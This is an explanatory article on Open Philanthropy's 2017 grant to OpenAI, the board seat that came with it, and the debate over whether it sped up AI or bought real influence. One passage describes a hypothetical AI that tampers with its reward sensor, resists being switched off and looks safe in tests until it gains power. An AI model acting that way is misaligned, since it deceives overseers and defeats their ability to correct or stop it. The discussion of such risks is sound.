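# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

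## OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the terms of the grant

In March 2017 the American foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which went to Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky. The foundation, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, believed that advanced AI might one day do catastrophic harm, and it wanted a say in how a leading laboratory dealt with that danger. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and became one of the most highly valued startups in the world. People who share the foundation's worry about AI have argued over the grant ever since, mainly about whether the money sped up the development of more capable AI and whether one board seat gave Open Philanthropy any real influence.

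### OpenAI in early 2017

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. It aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without having to earn a financial return. Ilya Sutskever, a well-known machine learning researcher, directed the research. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. The founders expected AI to eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task, and wrote that it was hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". A funder worried about the risks of AI therefore had some reason to see OpenAI as an ally.

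The announcement also said that nine backers, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, had committed a total of $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

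Most of that money never arrived. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. It published those figures during a legal fight with Musk, so it had a motive to make his share look small. But Musk himself gave a lower figure, $38 million, when he testified at the trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

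OpenAI was a small organisation at the time of the grant. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of $13.8 million and expenses of $11.2 million in 2016, its first full year. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported, citing the application for tax-exempt status, that OpenAI's early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman. OpenAI's *Team update* gave its headcount as 45, and Sutskever counted 55 people in an email of July 2017.

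### Open Philanthropy and its interest in AI

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded after struggling, as analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater, to decide where to give their own money. *Giving in the Light of Reason*, an independent 2018 profile in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes how the foundation got its donors. Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, was looking for a way to give away the fortune of her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She met Karnofsky and joined GiveWell's board in 2011. A joint research project called GiveWell Labs followed. It became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell during 2017. Moskovitz was worth about $14.3 billion at the end of that year, and the couple planned to give nearly all of it away in their lifetimes.

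Tuna, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who led the foundation's choice of causes, identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. They chose causes using three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little attention other funders give it, and whether a funder could make progress on it.

Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants rather than making them itself, and the money came from one of several legal entities, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Karnofsky explains in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a recommendation meant a staff member had proposed the grant and that he and Tuna had both approved it. If that procedure held for OpenAI, Karnofsky approved the grant and also took the board seat. Open Philanthropy was new to giving on this scale. According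 to the same post, it had recommended under $20 million of grants in 2015 and over $100 million in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

Karnofsky thought AI passed the three tests because the stakes were so high. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the foundation's main public statement on the subject from 2016, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects to be good on the whole but focused on two risks. An authoritarian government, a terrorist group or someone else could misuse the technology. Or a very capable system could cause an accident by pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly. In his example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal learns to tamper with the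 sensor that reports the reward, and to avoid being switched off while it does so. Such a system might look safe in every test and go wrong only once it had real power.

Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he worried that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems would skimp on precautions. The field also seemed neglected to him, even counting OpenAI. Musk was putting time and money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of that size working on the risks.

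### What the two sides agreed

The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything within its mission. Timelines Wiki dates it to March 2017. It paid $10 million a year for three years.

The $30 million was for general support, so OpenAI's managers could decide whether to spend it on safety researchers, bots that played video games or computer chips. Open Philanthropy could have paid for a named safety project instead, as funders often do, and it would then have been clear what the money bought. With general support, any influence the foundation had over those choices had to come from its relationship with OpenAI, and above all from the board seat.

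In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy based its case on a partnership that would let it "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues", and treated the money by itself as a secondary benefit. This account comes second-hand from *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), a critical blog post on which Hoffman quotes the write-up in the comments.

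Hoffman writes that the foundation "bought" the seat. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky said instead that young organisations routinely offer seats to their major early backers, and that Altman's attitude was closer to inviting the foundation onto the board than to selling it a seat. The difference matters for judging how much OpenAI needed the money, but in both accounts the seat came with the grant.

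### What one director can do

OpenAI's founders set it up as a US nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders. In an ordinary company, majority shareholders can replace the board. If a nonprofit has no voting members, only the courts and the state officials who supervise charities have authority over its board, and the directors usually choose their own successors. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit of this kind. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. Altman also planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

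On paper, the board held a great deal of power. A nonprofit's board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets, change the bylaws and decide whether to create or sell a subsidiary. But it acts as a body, normally by majority vote, so a single director cannot cancel a project, dismiss anyone or sign a contract on the organisation's behalf. Each director can vote, attend board meetings and see the organisation's books and records. A director can also ask for information, argue, raise a subject that the managers would rather avoid, put an objection in the minutes, or resign publicly.

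The law requires every director to act with care and with loyalty to the nonprofit and its purposes, whoever proposed them for the seat. Bloomberg reported that at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested Musk had breached these "fiduciary duties" by trying to hire OpenAI's researchers for his other companies while still a director. Karnofsky owed these duties to OpenAI's mission, not to Open Philanthropy. The two organisations' aims overlapped a lot, since both said they wanted AI to go well for humanity, but Karnofsky could not simply vote as the foundation wished or pass on whatever he heard in the boardroom.

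Karnofsky's vote carried less weight as OpenAI's board grew. OpenAI's filing for 2017 clearly lists five directors: Altman, Musk, Brockman, the chief operating officer Chris Clark, and Karnofsky. If all five served at once, Karnofsky needed two other directors' support to win a vote. The filing also lists Sutskever as "Research Dir.", which could be a job title or a board seat. The Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces a self-description of OpenAI from after 2019 that lists eight directors, three of them employees. On a board of eight, Karnofsky needed support from four others.

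Open Philanthropy had one board seat, no ownership, and no publicly known right to block a decision. Musk, by contrast, was asking for control at about the same time. In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and the terms they considered would have given Musk a majority interest and the right to fill four of twelve board seats, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have filled one each.

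Even a united board may have less power in practice than its bylaws give it. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, said that a very large amount of power seemed to lie with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft, according to DailyAI. OpenAI was by then a far larger business than it had been at the time of the grant six years earlier, so the 2017 board may not have been equally weak.

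### How large the grant was

The grant was very large by the foundation's standards. A single year's instalment to OpenAI nearly matched the roughly $11 million that the foundation recommended for all its work on AI risk in 2016. The table compares the $30 million with the main grants of that year, using the amounts in Karnofsky's review, and with one very small grant described in Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017).

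| Recipient of a 2016 grant | Amount | OpenAI's grant was larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | $5.56 million | 5.4 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | 12.5 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | about $2 million | 15 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $500,000 | 60 |
| AI Impacts | $32,000 | about 940 |

Hoffman estimated in April 2017 that the grant exceeded all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and later figures support this. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put the year's total for AI risk at about $40 million, three quarters of it for OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research. The OpenAI grant was 50% larger than the total the foundation recommended that year for either criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare.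 In 2018 the Stanford Social Innovation Review still described it as the foundation's biggest grant and put total AI safety funding at about $51 million, which leaves about $21 million for all other recipients combined.

Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, at $500,000, partly because a larger one might have signalled a stronger endorsement than it intended. When the OpenAI grant was announced, MIRI had received one sixtieth as much from the foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its write-up of a second grant of $3.75 million in October 2017, explains that this worry had faded because the foundation had by then recommended several more grants in the field.

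The $30 million grant was about 23% of the $130.5 million in contributions listed in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2019. Hoffman's post mentions the view that the price was low, since the grant was only 3% of the $1 billion promised to OpenAI.

### Dates

- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy recommends the grant, and Karnofsky joins the board.
- **21 February 2018:** Musk resigns from the board.
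- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, whose investors can earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in.
- **2021:** Karnofsky leaves the board. The filing for this year is the last in which OpenAI names him as a director.
- **November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman as chief executive. Altman returns within days, and most of the directors responsible leave.
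- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes a restructuring that keeps the nonprofit's board in charge of the business but makes it easier for investors to profit. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

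## The case for buying a voice inside a leading laboratory

Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly by the board seat. Hoffman quotes its write-up as saying that the case "hinges on" the partnership. Good Ventures said when it announced the grant that Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, described the grant as unusual in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He said the foundation was not just funding a group's existing plans but wanted "a really active partnership" in which the two organisations pooled their talents and resources.

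Karnofsky explained his thinking most fully in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a February 2018 interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The setting was friendly, since Good Ventures was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, as Wiblin told listeners. Karnofsky had also taken questions at an event in New York in May 2017, two months after the grant, and GiveWell (2017) published the transcript.

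These talks and Karnofsky's 2016 essays together make an argument in five steps. AI might transform the world within decades. A few laboratories would probably build it. Their early choices about governance, publication and safety staff would be hard to undo. A director could see such choices coming and influence them. A board seat was cheap while the laboratory was small. Karnofsky argued for the first two steps at length and left much of the rest implicit.

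### Why a laboratory, and why OpenAI

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI so that a system could qualify without matching people at everything. He gave Wiblin and Harris the example of an AI that could read scientific papers, propose experiments and greatly speed up science. He thought such an ability might arrive suddenly, as it had with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which went from beating no professionals to crushing all of them within months. If something similar happened in science, whoever was ahead might gain the sort of power that a couple of countries held at the start of the cold war. The world would then be much better off if hundreds of people had already spent their careers on the dangers.

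Karnofsky's 10% estimate for the next twenty years was loose. In 2016 he gave it only "moderate robustness", and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He also found it quite plausible that the technology was more than a century away. In 2018 he admitted that the foundation had not done "a wonderful job" on the estimate and was looking for someone to work on it full time. If the technology is more than a century away, a board seat at OpenAI, which was founded in 2015, was worth very little, because the laboratory might not exist when the technology arrives.

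Karnofsky wanted a seat at a laboratory because the field was moving out of the universities. He told GiveWell's audience in New York that the good jobs were in industry, along with perhaps half or more of the exciting research. The foundation could pay professors to work on safety, but it had no way to fund Google Brain or DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories. OpenAI ran the same kind of large experiments but was a charity. Karnofsky called it "basically an industry non-profit", and said later that the foundation had "jumped at the opportunity". Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because it was the one leading laboratory where a philanthropist's money could make much difference.

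A voice inside OpenAI is valuable only if OpenAI remains a leading laboratory. Nobody could be sure of that in 2017, when it was still small and was competing with Google. If it had fallen behind, Open Philanthropy would have helped make an unimportant laboratory safer. Having a dozen laboratories reach the front together would also be a problem, because a careful one might lose ground to careless ones. Karnofsky had warned about this kind of race in 2016.

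His partial answer was that a leading laboratory influences people far outside it. He gave Wiblin and Harris three examples:

- **Careers.** Jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were among the most desirable in the field. If those laboratories hired safety researchers and treated the work as important, students would see that they could build a career on it. In New York he had described the aim as changing OpenAI's culture until safety was as interesting and prestigious as the topics AI researchers already worked on.
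- **Publication.** A laboratory at the frontier has to decide which results to share. Karnofsky did not think OpenAI's results were dangerous in 2018, but he expected that some day such results might be, in the wrong hands. A group that works only on safety rarely faces this decision.
- **Advice to governments.** If transformative AI looked close, officials would probably turn to the people building it, and those people's views on safety would then count for a great deal.

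The case for acting in 2017 depends on some claim that a laboratory's early choices are hard to reverse. Otherwise the foundation could have waited to see which laboratory came out ahead. Karnofsky did not make this claim in the interview, but it is plausible for some choices. Nobody can unpublish a paper, and early employees tend to hire people who share their outlook. The claim is weaker for policies. When asked whether the grant was a bet on open publication, Dewey replied that OpenAI treated openness as a good starting point and would be "pragmatic and flexible" about it if a release looked harmful. That was reassuring about openness, but if OpenAI's leaders could set aside the principle in the organisation's own name, they could also set aside any policy a director had persuaded them to adopt.

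### What a director could do, and at what price

Karnofsky described the seat modestly, as an opportunity for the foundation to make its case to OpenAI about how to reduce the risks from AI. He would have only one vote, so he would have to rely mainly on persuasion, helped by early knowledge of OpenAI's plans and his part in overseeing its safety work.

The board seat could make a difference only if OpenAI's leaders would otherwise have made different choices and were open to persuasion, because one director could not stop them. Karnofsky's impressions in 2018 suggested that both conditions held. He thought the leaders were "genuinely and thoroughly, passionately committed to safety", but he had had plenty of disagreements with them about what that meant. He was optimistic about where the conversations were heading.

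The foundation could also offer the prospect of more money. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that when the grant came up for renewal, the foundation would ask whether OpenAI was on track to become an organisation that did everything it could for AI safety. If so, the foundation would be happy to continue, whether or not it deserved any credit. That is a sensible test for renewing a grant but a poor way to judge whether the seat was worth having, because OpenAI could pass without Karnofsky having changed anything. He also declined to separate his own contribution from OpenAI's, saying that a board member is part of the organisation. Outsiders would therefore have trouble judging the central claim of the case, even if it was true.

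A director may also come to see things as the laboratory does. While Karnofsky was on the board, the people he was supposed to influence were also his colleagues. But he said the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was "currently" filling it, which suggests that the foundation expected to keep its voice at OpenAI if he left.

If the foundation was ever going to have a voice at OpenAI, 2017 was a good time to get one. It could easily afford the $30 million grant, and a single year's instalment nearly equalled everything OpenAI had spent in 2016. The grant therefore made the foundation one of the laboratory's main backers. Once OpenAI was worth many billions, the same sum would not have bought anyone that standing.

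The grant resembled an early investment only in part. An early investor owns shares, which gain value as the company grows, but the foundation had only its board vote and whatever influence came from OpenAI still needing its goodwill. Both could count for less as OpenAI grew, so the seat might lose its value just when OpenAI became important enough for the seat to matter.

In addition to money, the arrangement required time from Karnofsky, the foundation's most senior employee, who took the board seat. He had written in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer at the foundation than funding.

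### A long shot by design

Open Philanthropy did not need every step to be likely, because it practised what Karnofsky called "hits-based giving". Like a venture capitalist, a funder can make ten big bets, lose nine, and still do very well if the tenth is a large enough success. His favourite example was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on better crops, which he credited with helping to save over a billion people from starvation.

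If transformative AI has Karnofsky's 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, purely for illustration, each of the other four steps has even odds, the chance that all five hold is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%. At $30 million a try, one success would cost $4.8 billion on average. "Success" here means only that OpenAI handles transformative AI somewhat better than it otherwise would have, which may not prevent a catastrophe. Still, Karnofsky thought the worst outcomes could do permanent damage to the whole world, and for someone who believes that, even $4.8 billion may be a good price. Because the even odds are invented, the calculation cannot show that the grant was wise, but it does show why long odds alone would not have put the foundation off.

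The venture capitalist's reasoning assumes that a failed bet loses only the money invested. At a GiveWell event in New York, an audience member asked about bets that might make things significantly worse. Speaking of the foundation's work in general, Karnofsky said he would choose the less controversial of two equally good options. But he said that if you refuse every risk of doing harm, you "lose a lot of your best opportunities". As safeguards, he proposed doing more homework than anyone else and behaving honourably.

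In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that a funder trying to do good in AI could easily do harm, for example by encouraging alarmist press coverage, provoking premature regulation or alienating leading researchers. His list did not include faster AI progress, the harm that critics of the grant would stress. He even counted slower progress among the likely costs of regulation, because he thought the systems of the day posed few risks and did a lot of good.

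Dewey doubted that funders had much effect on the speed of AI. He saw no good way for them to slow it down, because so much money and pressure lay behind it, and he thought that much safety research needed fairly capable systems to work with. But even if a foundation cannot slow AI down, it does not quite follow that $30 million cannot speed it up much. Money alone may be enough to speed up one small laboratory, without the cooperation of many people that slowing a whole field requires. Neither man discussed that possibility in his remarks.

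### The other ways to spend the money

The foundation could have restricted the same grant to safety research, but OpenAI could then have moved its own safety funds to other work. If OpenAI already planned to spend $5 million on safety, a restricted grant of $10 million might raise that spending by only $5 million and free the other $5 million for something else.

OpenAI was already doing safety research without the foundation's help. With DeepMind, its researchers developed a way to train an AI on human judgements. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one, until the system learns what the person wants. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. In New York, Karnofsky praised the work and said the foundation had not funded it.

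A restricted grant alone would not have given the foundation a say over publication or governance, which was a large part of what it wanted, but the foundation could have asked for both a board seat and a restriction. Karnofsky generally preferred to find people who already shared the foundation's aims and to attach very few conditions to their grants. That approach fits OpenAI poorly, because he also hoped to change its culture.

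Unpaid advice would have cost the foundation less than a board seat, but an adviser has no vote and hears only what the laboratory chooses to share. Hoffman points out that if OpenAI valued Karnofsky's views, it could have invited him over to talk. The two sides were already in touch, since the foundation had technical advisers who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Dewey. The foundation could also have offered Google's laboratories unpaid advice. Hoffman guessed that the foundation thought OpenAI undervalued Karnofsky's advice, and paid for a position in which it would count for more. A commenter on his post imagined that OpenAI might have given the seat for free, but she stressed that she had no inside information.

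The most obvious alternative was to fund outside safety groups, which the foundation was already doing. The year's three grants for technical safety research went to MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, according to Karnofsky's review of 2017. MIRI received more than half of the money, and the two university groups received about $2.75 million between them. Such groups have no product to promote and can criticise a laboratory freely.

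Open Philanthropy probably could not have put another $30 million to good use that year. Karnofsky had complained in 2016 that the field offered few projects ready for funding. Dewey found academic grants slow to arrange because he had to talk each professor through the problems. He also said the foundation was not sure how to build a field around strategy and policy at all.

The OpenAI grant did not leave these groups short of money either. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the foundation could fund the best opportunities it saw in AI and biosecurity without coming close to using up its capital. Staff time was the scarce resource, and the board seat left Karnofsky fewer hours to find and build up safety groups elsewhere.

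The foundation could also have stayed out. It judged grants by asking whether the money would do more good than the last dollar it would otherwise spend, and with billions still to give away, that was not a very demanding standard for $30 million. Staying out would have saved Karnofsky's time, but little else that the foundation was short of. It would also have meant giving up, probably for good, any say at the only leading laboratory open to it. The foundation would have kept its independence and its good name among people worried about AI, which Hoffman considered the real sacrifice in taking the seat.

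## The case against the grant

Hoffman argued in April 2017 that Open Philanthropy had given up a great deal for its board seat. Backers had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and the foundation was adding only 3% of that, so some people thought it had got the seat cheaply. He reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have offered the seat in return for something else, most obviously the foundation's public support. By becoming a major donor, Open Philanthropy vouched for OpenAI to everyone who worried about AI, which Hoffman called "mutual validation".

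On this view, OpenAI gained credit as a safety-minded project because a funder known for AI safety had backed it. Hoffman worried that this would sway someone who came to the subject a year later and had to decide where to put resources, though he did not expect it to sway people who already followed the subject. The newcomer would see OpenAI among the foundation's AI safety grants and take this as a recommendation. They would also see that the foundation funded the other safety groups, such as MIRI. If those groups had not clearly criticised OpenAI, the newcomer would assume that everyone agreed, even if nobody had said anything false.

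### What OpenAI wanted from the deal

Hoffman's inference depends on OpenAI not needing the money. One commenter replied that OpenAI's $1 billion was pledged rather than in hand, so $30 million available soon might matter a good deal. Most of the pledged money never arrived, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

Hoffman answered that if the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, then Open Philanthropy was "substantially scaling up an organization with a mission of increasing AI risk". If the money did not make OpenAI materially bigger, he argued, then what the foundation had given OpenAI was credibility.

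The dilemma is less tight than it looks. A grant can be useful money and an endorsement at the same time, which by Hoffman's lights would be worse than either. More importantly, the dilemma leaves out the benefit. Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky's influence to be worth the price, and showing that the price was real does not show that it was too high. Hoffman also took it for granted that OpenAI increased the risk. A commenter who blogs as Aceso Under Glass pointed out that if this was true, supporting OpenAI was a bad idea whether or not the foundation got a good deal. She thought Hoffman should argue for it directly and stop guessing at the social meaning of the grant. (She disclosed that she was a friend of the person who most closely linked the two organisations.)

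Commenters offered other explanations of what OpenAI got from the deal. Perhaps its leaders disagreed about AI risk, and a grant with a board seat was a compromise they could all accept. Or perhaps both sides meant the three years as a trial. If it went well, Open Philanthropy might continue giving $10 million a year or more, so OpenAI could gain much more than $30 million.

Hoffman complained that people kept supplying the foundation with good reasons it had not given, most of which implied that someone was misleading the public. He preferred to judge the explanation in the write-up. His objection is fair against one suggestion in the thread, that the money was for a secret project, but weak against the idea that the grant was a trial, which required no deception. Karnofsky said openly in 2018 that the foundation would decide whether to renew the grant by asking whether OpenAI was on track.

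Aceso Under Glass also questioned whether OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and, as far as she could tell, was getting all the talent it wanted. This is a serious objection, but being famous in Silicon Valley is not the same as being trusted by people who worry about AI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from earlier the same month, Hoffman reported that he had talked to many people in the AI risk community and found none who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea. If he was right, OpenAI lacked the approval of a small group, and Open Philanthropy could help win it. That approval would not have mattered much to most machine learning researchers, but it could have helped OpenAI hire people to work on safety and softened complaints from its natural critics.

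### The supposed slight to other groups

Hoffman also suggested that the sum was just large enough to "neg" the foundation's other AI safety grantees, that is, to put them down while appearing friendly. Aceso Under Glass objected strongly that supporting one organisation need not devalue the others, and that anyone who alleges a slight should bring evidence instead of assuming one by default.

There was little evidence that the grant was meant to belittle MIRI. One commenter remembered Hacker News users calling it a slap in the face to MIRI, but could not link to the remarks, which moderators or the users themselves seemed to have removed. Six months later the foundation recommended $3.75 million for MIRI, which is hard to reconcile with such an intent.

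Aceso Under Glass understood the resentment. People who had worried about AI before it was respectable had suffered socially for it. Now the subject was becoming mainstream, and the money was going to more presentable people who had dismissed the problem three years earlier. She thought this was painful but had almost nothing to do with who would do the best work. Hoffman thought the two were closely connected, and compared the situation to investing, where it matters whether someone buys something because of what it is worth or because they have timed the market well.

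Another commenter accepted most of Hoffman's account of the endorsement but could not decide whether it was harmful. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's combative public manner put off capable researchers, and that larger grants to other groups might help the field be taken seriously. The motive is pure speculation. But an endorsement effect need not be harmful, and Karnofsky would have counted it as a success if more AI researchers came to treat safety as a normal part of their job.

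### Why a bigger OpenAI might be dangerous

In his earlier post, Hoffman argued directly that OpenAI increased the risk. He considered both the possibility that the kind of research done at OpenAI and DeepMind leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the possibility that it does not.

Before OpenAI, DeepMind had a large enough lead to stop and check its work if it seemed close to building something dangerous. If OpenAI became a credible competitor, DeepMind could no longer do that without risking its lead. Hoffman was thinking mainly of a "fast takeoff", in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than anyone can correct it, so its makers have only one chance to get its goals right. A team that fears its rival will release an unsafe system may skip some precautions to get there first. The rival sees it hurrying, trusts it even less, and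 hurries too, so both teams can end up rushing even if both want a safe outcome. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would make this worse by helping other groups, some of them less careful, to catch up.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do little direct harm, but it would draw money, attention and recruits away from groups such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on the long-run problem. People who heard about AI safety and wanted to help would find an organisation whose main business was making AI more capable. Karnofsky's time would also go to OpenAI.

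Several commenters disputed the idea that only two labs were in the race. One wrote that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were also large and prestigious, that the groups at Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu probably were too, and that all four were older than OpenAI. Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was coming but thought DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start it. DeepMind's AlphaGo had humiliated the best players of Go, a game with deep roots in China, Korea and Japan, and he expected those countries' governments to respond. He thought the best hope was to make progress on safety as quickly as possible, and that OpenAI would help with that.

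Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI who said he was speaking only for himself, replied to Hoffman. He agreed that people are harder to coordinate when they are spread over more groups, but thought that one more well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would stay out because an extra competitor makes things worse, other things being equal. If not, Christiano argued, their real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well. He also thought that publishing results made little difference to safety, since anyone at the frontier in future would be limited by computers and researchers, not by access to papers from 2017. He conceded that OpenAI was not yet investing much in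 alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

Hoffman answered that if OpenAI was only one laboratory among many, its main effect was to absorb attention it did not deserve. That might slow AI research a little, but it would slow safety research more, because few other laboratories presented themselves as safety projects.

Christiano's question is the right one to ask about the grant because it bears on the purpose of the board seat. If OpenAI was going to exist and compete anyway, a funder could reasonably try to make it the best-behaved laboratory. Hoffman's argument about races applies much more directly to the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 than to a foundation that got involved fifteen months later. It counts against the grant only if the money made OpenAI a noticeably stronger competitor.

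### Constantin's objections

Sarah Constantin, commenting on the same post, opposed the grant for a different reason. She worried that it would give people too narrow an idea of AI safety. Christiano worked on "prosaic AI", systems built with roughly the methods that machine learning already used. Constantin had nothing against that work, but she thought its problem was much easier than MIRI's, which was to understand how any AI could be provably safe, including one that rewrites itself and far surpasses people. OpenAI was the biggest and most visible institution working on AI safety, and she expected that if Open Philanthropy backed it, technical people would conclude that there was nothing more to AI safety than the easier problem.

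Constantin called the idea that AI safety is basically machine learning "a dangerously seductive meme", because people would like to believe they can solve the most important problems without giving up any professional success. If the idea were true, machine learning researchers could move into safety work and back out again without hurting their careers. She believed the core of the problem would require whole new fields of mathematics or computer science.

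Christiano replied that, as he understood it, MIRI believed his approach could not work at all. He thought there was about an even chance that it could, and that researchers should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind an extremely hard one. The leading AI systems of the following decade did come out of machine learning, so somebody had to work out how to make such systems safe. That supports Christiano's choice of problem, but it does not show that his methods are enough. Constantin's fear was also about systems stronger than the ones Christiano had in mind.

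Her other objection was about accountability. The foundation's write-up, she wrote, treated OpenAI as the best candidate for a partnership, without surveying the people and organisations working on AI safety and explaining why OpenAI was the best of them. GiveWell compared charities and recommended the most effective ones, and outsiders could check its reasoning. Constantin wrote that a funder that gives to whoever it hopes to influence is much harder to check, because the good it does happens in private. She also thought the personal connections between the two organisations made the grant look like nepotism from the outside.

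Aceso Under Glass answered that Open Philanthropy made grants to change as much as possible, not to award prizes in a fair contest. The foundation had said publicly that it was not simply looking for the best charity, and the other major laboratories could not take donations. These are decent reasons for choosing OpenAI, but they don't address how to check the results. When 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky the next year about OpenAI's progress, he would not separate his own contribution from everyone else's, roughly as Constantin had predicted.

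### The charge after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its competitors hurried to release their own chatbots. The race that Hoffman had considered the less likely outcome now seemed to be under way. Critics combined the earlier complaints into a larger one, that people who feared AI had helped to fund, staff and legitimise the laboratory that started the race.

Much of this criticism is about OpenAI's existence rather than the grant. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an essay on how the safety movement seeks power, notes that AI safety advocates helped found three leading laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has condemned OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. His criticism of the founders compares the actual world with one in which OpenAI never existed.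 A critic of Open Philanthropy has to compare the actual world with one in which OpenAI existed without the $30 million or Karnofsky on its board, and that difference is much smaller and harder to see.

Yudkowsky criticized the funder more directly in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally, especially those in Oxford, had been badly wrong about how soon advanced AI would come and how likely it was to end in ruin. He said that these views had controlled the funding and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He invited readers to prove him wrong before he published a fuller critique.

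It is not obvious how this applies to the OpenAI grant. If Karnofsky had thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, he would have seen more value in buying a voice at a leading laboratory, but also more reason to fear speeding up its work. Yudkowsky's complaint about the odds of ruin has clearer implications, because a funder who expected advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world stopped building it would hardly give general support to people trying to build it.

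Torres makes a less direct criticism in *TESCREAL*. The title is an acronym for a group of movements that begins with transhumanism and ends with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the race to AGI grew out of these movements, which have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and became influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. On this account, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were never really on different sides, and a grant from one to the other was to be expected. Even if this history is right, we can learn from it about motives and shared ideas, but not about what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million.

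Around 2022 a writer using the name Agrippa asked, in *Agrippa's Shortform*, why so many people in effective altruism worked on AI capabilities or sold AI products. Agrippa had thought everyone agreed that such work was terrible, and wrote that people in the movement would not welcome a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and that this seemed worse. Agrippa partly blamed 80,000 Hours, which as far as Agrippa knew still advertised ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

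The replies included most of the standard defences. A job in capabilities is often the best way to learn the skills needed for safety research. If people who care about safety refuse to work at the top laboratories, less careful people will take their places. People who care about safety had already set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Shunning the laboratories might also backfire, because the safety community was much smaller than the rest of the field.

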